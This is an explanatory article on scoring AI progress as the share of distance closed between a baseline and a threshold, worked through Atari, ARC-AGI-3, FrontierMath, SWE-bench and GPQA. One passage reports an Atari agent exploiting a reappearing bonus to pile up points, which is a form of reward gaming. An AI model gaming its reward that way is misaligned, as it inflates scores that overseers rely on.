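# Measuring AI progress toward superhuman capability as the share of distance closed between a baseline and a threshold

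## What the measure is and where it comes from

One way to report progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to choose a starting point and a target for some ability, then state how much of the distance between them AI systems have covered. The starting point might be the results of random guessing, and the target the results of human experts. If the target is above anything people have achieved, the figure measures progress toward superhuman ability. Researchers who train programs to play video games have scored them this way since the mid-2010s. More recently, executives at AI companies have begun to describe the progress of AI as a whole in the same terms, usually without a test to support the claim.

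Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), has described progress as a percentage of the way to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose name for a system about as able as people across most intellectual work. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview that the audio directory Radio and Podcast (2026) dates to 1 April 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether the world already had AGI. Brockman replied that he was "basically like 70-80% there". In August Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told TIME that the company had come about 80% of the way. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which relays Chen's remark, adds that the figure is an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists for checking it.

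The two statements don't establish whether OpenAI got closer between April and August. The company may have gained ten points, or none. Brockman more or less conceded this when he asked where one should draw "the cut line" and said that the answer was, for now, more a vibe than science. By September the answers differed even more. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) lists three from three OpenAI executives within ten days: Chen put the figure at 80%, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite there but would have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year, and Brockman said AGI had become more of a spiritual concept. The article attributes the disagreement to the lack of an agreed standard.

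A percentage of this kind is meaningful only if its author specifies a start, an end and a scale. OpenAI has a rough end in its definition of AGI, which Infobae gives as a highly autonomous AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Neither Brockman nor Chen named a start or a scale. Brockman said in the same interview that the models released around December 2025 went from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to doing about 80%. He did not offer this as the scale behind his other figure, but it can show how the percentage for the same system changes with the start and end chosen. If the start is no tasks and the end is all of them, AI is 80% of the way. If the start is the 20% that the earlier models could do, AI has covered 60 of the remaining 80 points, or 75%. If the start is zero and 90% of tasks would be enough to count as AGI, the figure is 89%. If "most" work means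 just over half, 80% of tasks is well past the end, though doing a task does not necessarily mean outperforming a person at it.

### Tests, scores and capabilities

Replacing an impression of AI progress with a measurement requires a test. The test is given to a model, a program that has learned from data how to produce answers, computer code or moves in a game. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it does correctly, but it can also be points in a game or a rating from head-to-head comparisons. A domain is a field of tasks that testers score separately, such as mathematics, software engineering or persuasion.

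A benchmark score is only evidence of a capability, which is what the model can dependably do in the field, including on tasks the benchmark leaves out. Ethan Mollick gives an example in *Superhuman?*, an essay published in One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. A later paper re-examined the comparison and put the model in the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The percentiles were lower because the comparison group had changed. Mollick also notes that the exam questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case part of the score reflects memory. Even a fair percentile wouldn't show whether the model could do a lawyer's job, since people can pass the bar without being good lawyers.

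Results on benchmarks and in actual work can differ widely. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete at an 80% success rate. The estimate based on benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's use of AI, and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing against fast forecasts, and his benchmark estimate is itself extrapolated from an index of model ability, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from the difference between tests and work. However, the extrapolation would have to be enormously wrong to explain the whole gap.

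The share of distance closed directly measures change in benchmark scores. How well it reflects change in capabilities depends on the benchmark, and no calculation using the scores can correct for a benchmark that tests the wrong thing.

### The formula

Let s be the model's current score, b the baseline (the score that counts as zero progress) and t the threshold (the score that counts as the target reached). The fraction closed is

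P = (s − b) / (t − b).

P is 0 when the model scores at the baseline and 1 when it scores at the threshold. It is above 1 if the model goes past the threshold and below 0 if the model does worse than the baseline, as sometimes happens.

For a worked example, take MMLU, a multiple-choice quiz on a wide range of academic and professional subjects that was for some years the most common test of general knowledge in AI. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. According to One Useful Thing, people without special training score 35% and experts about 90% in their own fields, while the largest version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, reached 86%. With guessing as the baseline and experts as the threshold,

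P = (86 − 25) / (90 − 25) = 61 / 65 ≈ 0.94.

On this test, Llama 3 had closed 94% of the distance from guessing to expert knowledge. If the baseline is instead the non-specialists' score of 35%, P is 51/55, or 93%. Changing the baseline makes almost no difference here, and the algebra below shows why.

Now add a second domain, programming, with invented numbers. The benchmark asks for working code, so guessing earns nothing and b is 0. Expert programmers solve 80% of the tasks. A model that solves 40% has a P of 40/80, or 0.5. A model that scored the same 40% on MMLU would have a P of 15/65, or 0.23, because most of its 40% is what guessing would have earned anyway. This is the main attraction of the measure. Raw scores from two benchmarks do not compare, whereas two values of P at least answer the same question, namely how far along this model is between these two marks. (Whether anyone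 may then average the two values is a separate problem.)

P is the same in any unit, whether one counts percentages or correct answers. But it relies on the assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and One Useful Thing notes that nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% on MMLU is as hard as going from 40% to 41%.

### Atari: the same agents on two scales

The measure in this form goes back to work on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The games suit reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (an "agent") tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A software package called the Arcade Learning Environment offers more than 60 of them. Each game counts points differently, so the same score can be good in one game and poor in another. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a single learning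 program that reached reasonable scores on many of the games with the same settings. They summarised its results with what became known as the human-normalised score, which counts random play as 0% and the score of a human games tester as 100%. This is P, written as a percentage. The Atari papers call the tester's score the "human baseline", although it marks the far end of the scale and is therefore the threshold t. The papers also disagree about who introduced the measure. *GDI* (2021), a later paper on game-playing agents, credits the creators of the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013, while others credit Mnih.

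The score became widely used, and agents improved on it quickly. By 2020 an agent called Agent57 had passed the tester in all 57 games in the standard set, which put P above 1 in each. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) reports that Agent57's creators, Badia and colleagues, claimed superhuman performance on that basis.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) had already objected to such claims in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* They collected the human world records, which were available for 58 of the 61 games they studied, and placed them on the usual scale. The median record was about 4,400%. The mean was about 99,300%, because the records in a few games were extremely far above the tester's scores. Rainbow, then the leading agent, had a median of about 200%, which is twice the tester's score but far below the median record.

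They then made the world record the new 100% and left random play at 0%. For any single game the conversion is simple:

new P = old P × (old t − b) / (new t − b).

If the record is 4,400% on the old scale, the new distance is 44 times the old one, and an agent at 200% drops to about 4.5%. Medians over many games need not scale this exactly, but the published result is close. The scores Rainbow's creators reported have a median of 4.2% when the records are the threshold, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. Toromanoff and colleagues also built a stronger agent, Rainbow-IQN, which had a median of 3.1% under their stricter test rules and beat the record in four games. They wrote that for half of the games it was "only 3% of the way" from random play to the best human play.

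Time limits explain very little of the gap between the agents and the record holders. Earlier papers stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes, while the record holders had played for hours, and in an easy game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows with the time allowed. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, Rainbow-IQN's median rose only from 2.6% (at 5 minutes) to 3.1%. The comparison may still be unfair because a record is somebody's best game ever, whereas the agent's score was an average over 100 consecutive games. Nobody seems to have tested how much this difference matters.

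That difference counts against the agents to some degree, though it could hardly account for a median as low as 3%.

The agents' play also showed failings that the older scale had hidden. In Bowling, the training procedure capped every reward at one point, so a perfect run of strikes was worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to avoid strikes. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. *GDI* and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* both take up the objection, and the latter argues for making world records a standard part of Atari testing. Rainbow's "200%" and "4%" describe the same agent and differ only in the choice of t.

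### Charts with people at zero

A second group of charts uses the same calculation but labels the endpoints differently. Douwe Kiela and colleagues charted AI results on well-known benchmarks, from handwriting recognition to reading comprehension, and the research site Our World in Data publishes a widely seen version. Human performance is at zero, and the first AI result on each benchmark is at −100. Many of the lines rise past zero.

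When b is the first result and t is human performance, the height of a line is 100 × (P − 1), so a model that has closed 94% of the distance appears at −6. Every line starts at −100, whatever the first result was, so its starting point doesn't show how capable the first model was. The same gain in score raises a line more when the first result was closer to human performance. For example, if people score 90 on two benchmarks and the first model scored 30 on one and 80 on the other, a later gain of 5 points raises the first line by about 8 and the second by 50. A steep line may therefore mean that AI improved suddenly on a benchmark, or that the benchmark appeared when models were already nearly as good as people.

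A line reaches zero when the model's score s equals the human score t, whatever the baseline b. A reader who only wants to know whether a model has passed the human score can therefore ignore the baseline, but it affects the line's slope.

### Which end of the scale matters more

This is a special case of a general rule about errors. Suppose that s is right but that the threshold or the baseline is slightly off. The effect on P is the derivative of the formula with respect to each:

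∂P/∂t = −(s − b) / (t − b)² = −P / (t − b)

∂P/∂b = −(t − s) / (t − b)² = −(1 − P) / (t − b)

Below the threshold both are negative, so raising either mark lowers P. Dividing the first by the second gives the effect of a small error in t relative to an equal error in b:

P / (1 − P).

| Fraction closed, P | Effect of an error in t, relative to an equal error in b |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
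| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

An error in the threshold affects P more than an equal error in the baseline once P is above 0.5, and less when P is below it. At P = 0.9, the threshold error matters nine times as much. On MMLU, if the true expert score were 95 instead of 90, Llama 3's P would fall from 94% to 87%. Raising the baseline by the same 5 points, from 25 to 30, would lower it only to 93%. This is also why the choice between guessing and non-specialists as the baseline made so little difference above. At Brockman's 70 to 80%, taken at face value, an error in the position of AGI would count between 2.3 and 4 times as much as an equal error in the starting point, so he had reason to worry about the cut line.

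The rule holds only for small errors. Changing the threshold from the Atari tester's score to the world record multiplied the distance from baseline to threshold by 44 in the median game, and a change that large requires recomputing P.

It also assumes that the errors in b and t are equal, which they seldom are in practice. On Atari, a computer can play at random thousands of times, so b is known almost exactly, while t comes from one human tester's play. Error in t affects P more than error in b does once P / (1 − P) exceeds the error in b divided by the error in t. If t is ten times as uncertain as b, this happens at P = 1/11, or about 9%. If b is instead ten times as uncertain as t, perhaps because it comes from an early model's result that nobody has managed to reproduce, error in b matters more until the model has closed about 91% of the distance.

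## The baseline and the current score

Four baselines are common: the score from random guessing, the first result any model achieved, the best model's result on a fixed date, and the score of a person without training in the field. They can give very different values of P for the same model. The current score s can also vary for the same model, because it depends on the software around the model, the number of attempts, the money spent and the quality of the test items. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides figures for most of these baselines and factors.

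### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

The test consists of 135 games, each with at least six levels. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the actions do. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop started, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning something new. It measures that efficiency by the number of actions a player needs the first time they play a game, counting only actions that affect the game and not any thinking the player does.

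For each level, let a be the number of actions the model takes and h the human reference, which is the median count among first-time players who finished the level. The model's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

or zero if it doesn't finish. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's rule in this form. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which allows slightly more credit for very fast play.) The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished. The overall score is the average over games.

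In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model that needs twice the human number of actions keeps only 25% of the credit. If it finishes all six levels at that rate, it scores 25%. A model that completes the first three levels in the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%, so it ranks above the model that finished all six. The Foundation squares the ratio of human to model actions because it considers half credit too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions.

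momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this comes close to a binary measure of whether a system matches the best human. The results described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* partly bear this out: once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally needs about as many actions as a person does.

The Foundation changed the scoring within weeks of the launch. At first h was the second-best person's count, so a single lucky run could set it. In April the Foundation changed h to the median and raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this added about half a percentage point to scores, for people and AI alike. That is about as large as the best launch score under the new rules, 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who uses a launch result as the baseline therefore has to check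 which rules produced it.

Fifteen of the games changed on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the human action counts before and after and found that two games became easier and two hardly changed, which leaves eleven with higher counts. The paper treats a higher count as a sign of a harder game. But the reference changed from the second-best player to the median player, who needs more actions, and this could account for some of the rise.

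### Four zeros for one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one configuration and 99.9% in another. With the threshold at 100%, the four baselines give these values of P:

| Baseline | b | P when s = 62.7% | P when s = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | about 0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Best of the first models tested, March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.5% | 99.9% |
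| Best model on 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | 46.6% | 99.9% |
| Average untrained person | 48% | 28.3% | 99.8% |

At the lower score, Astra had closed either 63% or 28% of the distance, depending on the baseline. At 99.9%, the choice of baseline makes little difference.

Random play is the easiest baseline to reproduce, and it scores practically zero on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation allowed random play to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but tolerated lucky wins on opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In one seven-level game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. That level carries 1/28 of the game's weight, so these wins add about 0.01% of the game's score per try on average.

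The first result depends on which system was tested first. Opus 4.6 had the best score of four leading models at launch. But the Foundation had already held a preview competition in the summer of 2025, and the winner, a small neural network called StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. If that counts as the first result, P for Astra's lower score is 57%. This comparison is only approximate because the preview games were not the final set.

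A fixed date gives every domain the same starting time, which suits a question such as how far AI has come since July. But P then leaves out everything that models achieved before that date. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 30.16% in the table as the score of Claude Opus 5.

An untrained person's score is the baseline with the clearest everyday meaning, but it can put capable models below zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%, based on logs of people playing the 25 public games. Astra's scores come from a separate, harder set of games, where the human average is probably lower, so the 28.3% in the table is probably too low. On the public games, the best score OpenAI reported for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was 38.3%, which gives a P of −19% against the 48% baseline. Both ends of this scale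 come from the same testers, but 48% is the average over everyone who played, while 100% is the median among those who finished each level.

### Tests made from what models fail

Many benchmark makers deliberately design their tests so that AI models score near zero at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on its previous competition, describes every ARC test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". P therefore depends heavily on the age of the test. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the gap reflects a real difference in what the tests require, since only ARC-AGI-3 makes the model explore. But it would be odd to conclude from the ARC-AGI-3 score that GPT-5.6 had made little progress toward superhuman capability.

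Suppose a field has 1,000 possible questions and the best current model answers 600 of them correctly. A test maker discards those 600 and publishes the other 400. The model scores 0% on the published test. A later model that answers 700 of the original 1,000, including all of the old 600, scores 100 out of 400, or 25%. The later model improves by 10 percentage points on the full pool but by 25 on the test.

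The formula also gives that 25% on the full pool if the older model's score is the baseline: (70 − 60) / (100 − 60). Discarding the questions that today's best model can answer is therefore the same as using the best model on a fixed date as the baseline, except that readers can't tell from the score that this was done.

Part of the early rise in scores may not be progress, because models often answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose the older model always gets 500 of the questions right, never gets 300 right, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. In the test maker's run, it fails about 400 questions, about 100 of them by chance. If the same model then takes the published test, made up of those 400 questions, it should get about 50 right, so its score rises from 0% to about 12.5% without any improvement in the model. Test makers can reduce this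 effect by keeping only questions that the model fails in several runs. The effect can also distort a combined index whenever a new test of this kind is added.

Selection can explain why Opus 4.6 started at 0.50%. It can't explain how Astra reached 62.7% six months later.

### Two harnesses, two scores

A model's harness is the software around it during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. OpenAI's July 2026 post shows how much the harness can affect a score. With the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model could see recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning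 and one, called compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest messages. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, with no company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which relays the reply, the main dispute is whether the official test ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its complaint is reasonable, because a test that erases a model's reasoning after each move measures both how well the model learns and how well it takes notes.

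When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9% respectively. With the launch score as the baseline, the fractions closed are

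Standard: P = (62.7 − 0.50) / (100 − 0.50) ≈ 0.625

Provider Adapter: P = (99.9 − 0.50) / (100 − 0.50) ≈ 0.999.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter figure shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity in action efficiency. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

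A model can score 100% without matching the median person's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says otherwise. In a six-level game, a model that uses about 7% fewer actions than the median person on levels 2 to 6 earns 1.15 on each. Those levels have a combined weight of 20, so the model earns 23 points from them. Only 21 points are available in the whole game, so it gets full marks however slowly it finishes level 1.

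The right score for Astra depends on the purpose. The 99.9% score shows what the model can do when its memory works as OpenAI intended. For measuring progress since March, 62.7% is safer, because the launch models also ran under minimal conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. The article also points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

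When people write a harness for particular games, a model's score with it partly measures how well those people understood the games. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

More recent results have made the series harder to interpret. As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the recent figures presumably come from the Provider Adapter. A chart drawn from this list would rise from 30.16% in July to 99.95% in September, partly because the harness changed. The test is also close to saturation, meaning that the leading systems all score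 too near the maximum for it to distinguish them.

### Attempts, budgets and familiar items

A single run can give a misleading score even when the harness stays the same. *When the harness decides success* (2026) lists every run its researchers made on several ARC-AGI-3 games. On one game, configuration A scored 58.17% in its first run and 18.11% in its second, while configuration B scored 100.00% in its only run. Configuration B may well be better, but with so few runs, chance could explain much of the gap.

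Giving a model several attempts at each problem raises its score if any success counts. On *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight (17%) in at least one of the runs.

Limits on the resources a system can use also affect the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates contest entries, which must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, from systems that use commercial models without a limit. ARC Prize's official tests limit actions on each level to five times the human median. This lowers a model's score very little, because a level finished at the limit earns only 4%. The limit on cost matters more. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only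 systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude all of Astra's runs, the cheapest of which cost $17,332.

Developers can study public items, so scores on them tend to be higher. ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private and excludes public-game results from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. On 29 July 2026, its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, listed a system called Tycho at 100.0% on the public games. Five days earlier, Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on the private games used for official tests.

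A model's training data may also have included the test material. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but it doesn't prove that the model had memorised any answers.

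FrontierMath allows a rough check for leaked answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI can access (11%). Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a leak.

### Faulty items

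FrontierMath's more serious trouble was errors in its problems. In January 2026 Epoch AI adjusted several models' scores after finding a grading mistake in one Tier 4 problem and a wording mistake in another, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. By May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected edition came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 of the original 50.

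If correct answers to all 19 of those problems were marked wrong, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored 62% on the original set, so nobody could have reached a threshold of 100% by doing the mathematics correctly.

The revision also means that scores from before and after it can't be compared directly. Suppose a model got 15 of the original 50 problems right, or 30%. If the revision removes seven problems that the model failed, its score becomes 15 of 43, or 35%. If the corrections also show that four more of its answers were right, its score becomes 19 of 43, or 44%, which is 14 points higher than before for the same answers. Actual scores did rise, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI has since scored a selection of earlier models on the corrected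 set, which is the right fix because b and s must come from the same edition.

The break affects P less when a model's score is close to the threshold. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for Astra in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. Using 6.3% as the baseline and 98% as the current score gives a P of 97.9%, although the two scores come from different editions. If o4-mini had scored 15% on the corrected problems, P would be 97.6%. For a model scoring 44%, the same change of baseline would lower P from 40% to 34%.

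OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks in which a model's code must pass automatic tests. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

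OpenAI looked only at tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. Faulty tasks are likely to be more common in that group, because even a model that solves them correctly will be marked wrong. For the same reason, a test maker who builds a new benchmark from tasks that current models fail will collect faulty tasks along with difficult ones.

If those 82 tasks reject every correct solution, a model can score at most about 84% through skill alone. A model that scores 80% has then closed 80% of the distance from zero to a perfect score, but about 96% of the distance from zero to that maximum. If the model remembered some of the solutions from training, both figures are too high.

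## Human thresholds: which people, under which conditions

A measured human threshold is the score that particular people earned on a test under particular conditions. Two careful research teams can therefore report different human scores for the same test, and a model can exceed one but not the other. Other thresholds are estimates. In the MMLU example above, the 90% for experts is an estimate from the paper that introduced the benchmark, not a score from experts who took the test.

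### Kinds of human reference

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects published human scores to place groups of people on the same scale as AI models. It sorts them into four tiers and adds a category for groups whose answers researchers pool. Crowd workers do short online tasks for small payments, usually through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Educated generalists have advanced training in another field. Domain experts hold or are working toward a PhD in the subject, or practise it professionally. Top performers include winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

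| Kind of reference | Benchmark | Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% |
| Educated generalists | GPQA Diamond | People with, or working toward, PhDs in other fields | 21.9% |
| Educated generalist | MATH, hardest level | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| Domain experts | GPQA Diamond | People with, or working toward, PhDs in the field | 81.2% |
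| Top performer | MATH, hardest level | One three-time Olympiad gold medallist | 90% |
| Pooled group | FrontierMath | Teams of mathematics undergraduates and experts, 40 people in all | 35% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model that scores 60% has closed 150% of the distance from zero to a PhD student's score and 67% of the distance to a medallist's score. Each threshold is based on a single person.

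Expertise matters less when a test requires no special knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on the grid puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* and asked about their jobs, programming skill and mathematical background. None of these was clearly related to performance.

Pooling several people's answers can raise a human score a great deal, depending on the method. With a majority vote, if five people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong. If each person has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Another method counts a problem as solved if anyone in the group solves it, which can never lower the score. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them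 will solve it 97% of the time.

The 35% human score on FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one team solved. A fair comparison would also give the model several attempts, or pool several models.

### Time, tools, pay, practice and sample size

The same people can score very differently under different conditions, and time limits may have the largest effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. If the baseline is zero, a headline could correctly report P as about 400% under the two-hour limit or about 50% under the 32-hour limit.

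Access to tools also matters. Margondai and colleagues also discuss a test on 304 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an AI system got 80 to 85.5% right and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. That restriction is reasonable for comparing what a doctor and a model can work out unaided, but the result does not show how the model compares with a doctor at work, who can look things up or ask a specialist.

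Pay affects how hard people try, although the size of the effect is hard to isolate. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) list hourly rates from $3.60 to $23.75 for the people who produced the human scores on one suite of language tests. They suspect that low pay explains part of the models' lead on the lowest-paid task. The ARC-AGI-2 testers earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, or about $77 to $100 an hour, plus $5 per task solved.

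Differences in practice between the model and the people tested usually favour the model. On OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, the human reference of 72.4% comes from computer science students who did not know the software. People who use those programs every day would presumably do better, so a score above 72.4% shows only that a model outperforms capable beginners.

Small samples are also common. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection, the human score comes from three volunteers on one visual test and from nine people on SimpleBench, a common-sense test. Suppose nine people average 84% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average is 15/√9, or 5 points, so the true average could easily be anywhere from 74% to 94%. If a model scores 80% on that test and the baseline is zero, P could be anywhere from 85% to 108%.

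A test maker who recruits only a few people, pays them badly, gives them little time and takes away their tools will get a low human score, which models will pass early. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This removes the most obvious unfairness but leaves open which conditions to choose. RE-Bench shows that the length of a shared time limit can determine whether people or AI systems score higher.

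### GPQA Diamond and its two expert scores

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that PhD-level experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. AI companies often report scores on a subset called Diamond. Guessing earns 25%, as on MMLU. PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7% on Diamond, and another group who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant fields scored 81.2%.

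For a model that scores 70%,

P = (70 − 25) / (69.7 − 25) = 45 / 44.7 ≈ 1.01

P = (70 − 25) / (81.2 − 25) = 45 / 56.2 ≈ 0.80.

The model has closed 101% of the distance to one sample of experts and 80% of the distance to the other. A company could therefore say that the model has reached expert level, while a critic could say that it still has a fifth of the distance to close, and both would be using correct numbers.

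The non-experts' 21.9% can't serve as a threshold because it is below the baseline. The distance t − b would be −3.1 points, and a model at 70% would have a P of about −1,450%.

The non-experts' score also suggests why the two expert scores differ. It is below the guessing rate, as one would expect if the subset's makers had kept questions that their own non-experts tended to get wrong and their own experts tended to get right. Experts on the full question set scored 65%, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts themselves recognised, according to Margondai and colleagues. If selection of this kind raised the 81.2%, a fresh group of experts should score lower on the same questions, as OpenAI's did. That makes 69.7% the better estimate of how a new expert would perform. However, the two scores alone can't rule out that OpenAI's experts were less able or less motivated.

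Once a model is far ahead of the experts, the choice of expert score makes less difference to whether it has passed them. OpenAI uses an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA and reports 39% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. If these scores apply to the Diamond questions, GPT-5.2 had passed both expert scores, closing 150% of the distance to the lower one and 119% of the distance to the higher one. The choice would still change the date on which AI first passed the experts, and any forecast that uses that date.

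### One person or a panel on ARC-AGI-2

The same problem is larger on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize has said that individual test-takers score 60% on average and that people can solve 100% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, which is 154% of the distance from zero to the individual average and 92.5% of the distance from zero to 100%.

Even the average depends on the counting method. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of 13,405 attempts succeeded, but many of those attempts were on candidate tasks left out of the benchmark. On the final tasks, people succeeded in 66% of attempts at individual test grids, or 75% when the researchers aggregated results by task. Any view of a task that lasted longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on was counted as having failed it. GPT-5.6 is well above the average person by any of these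 counts, having closed 123% of the distance even when the threshold is 75%.

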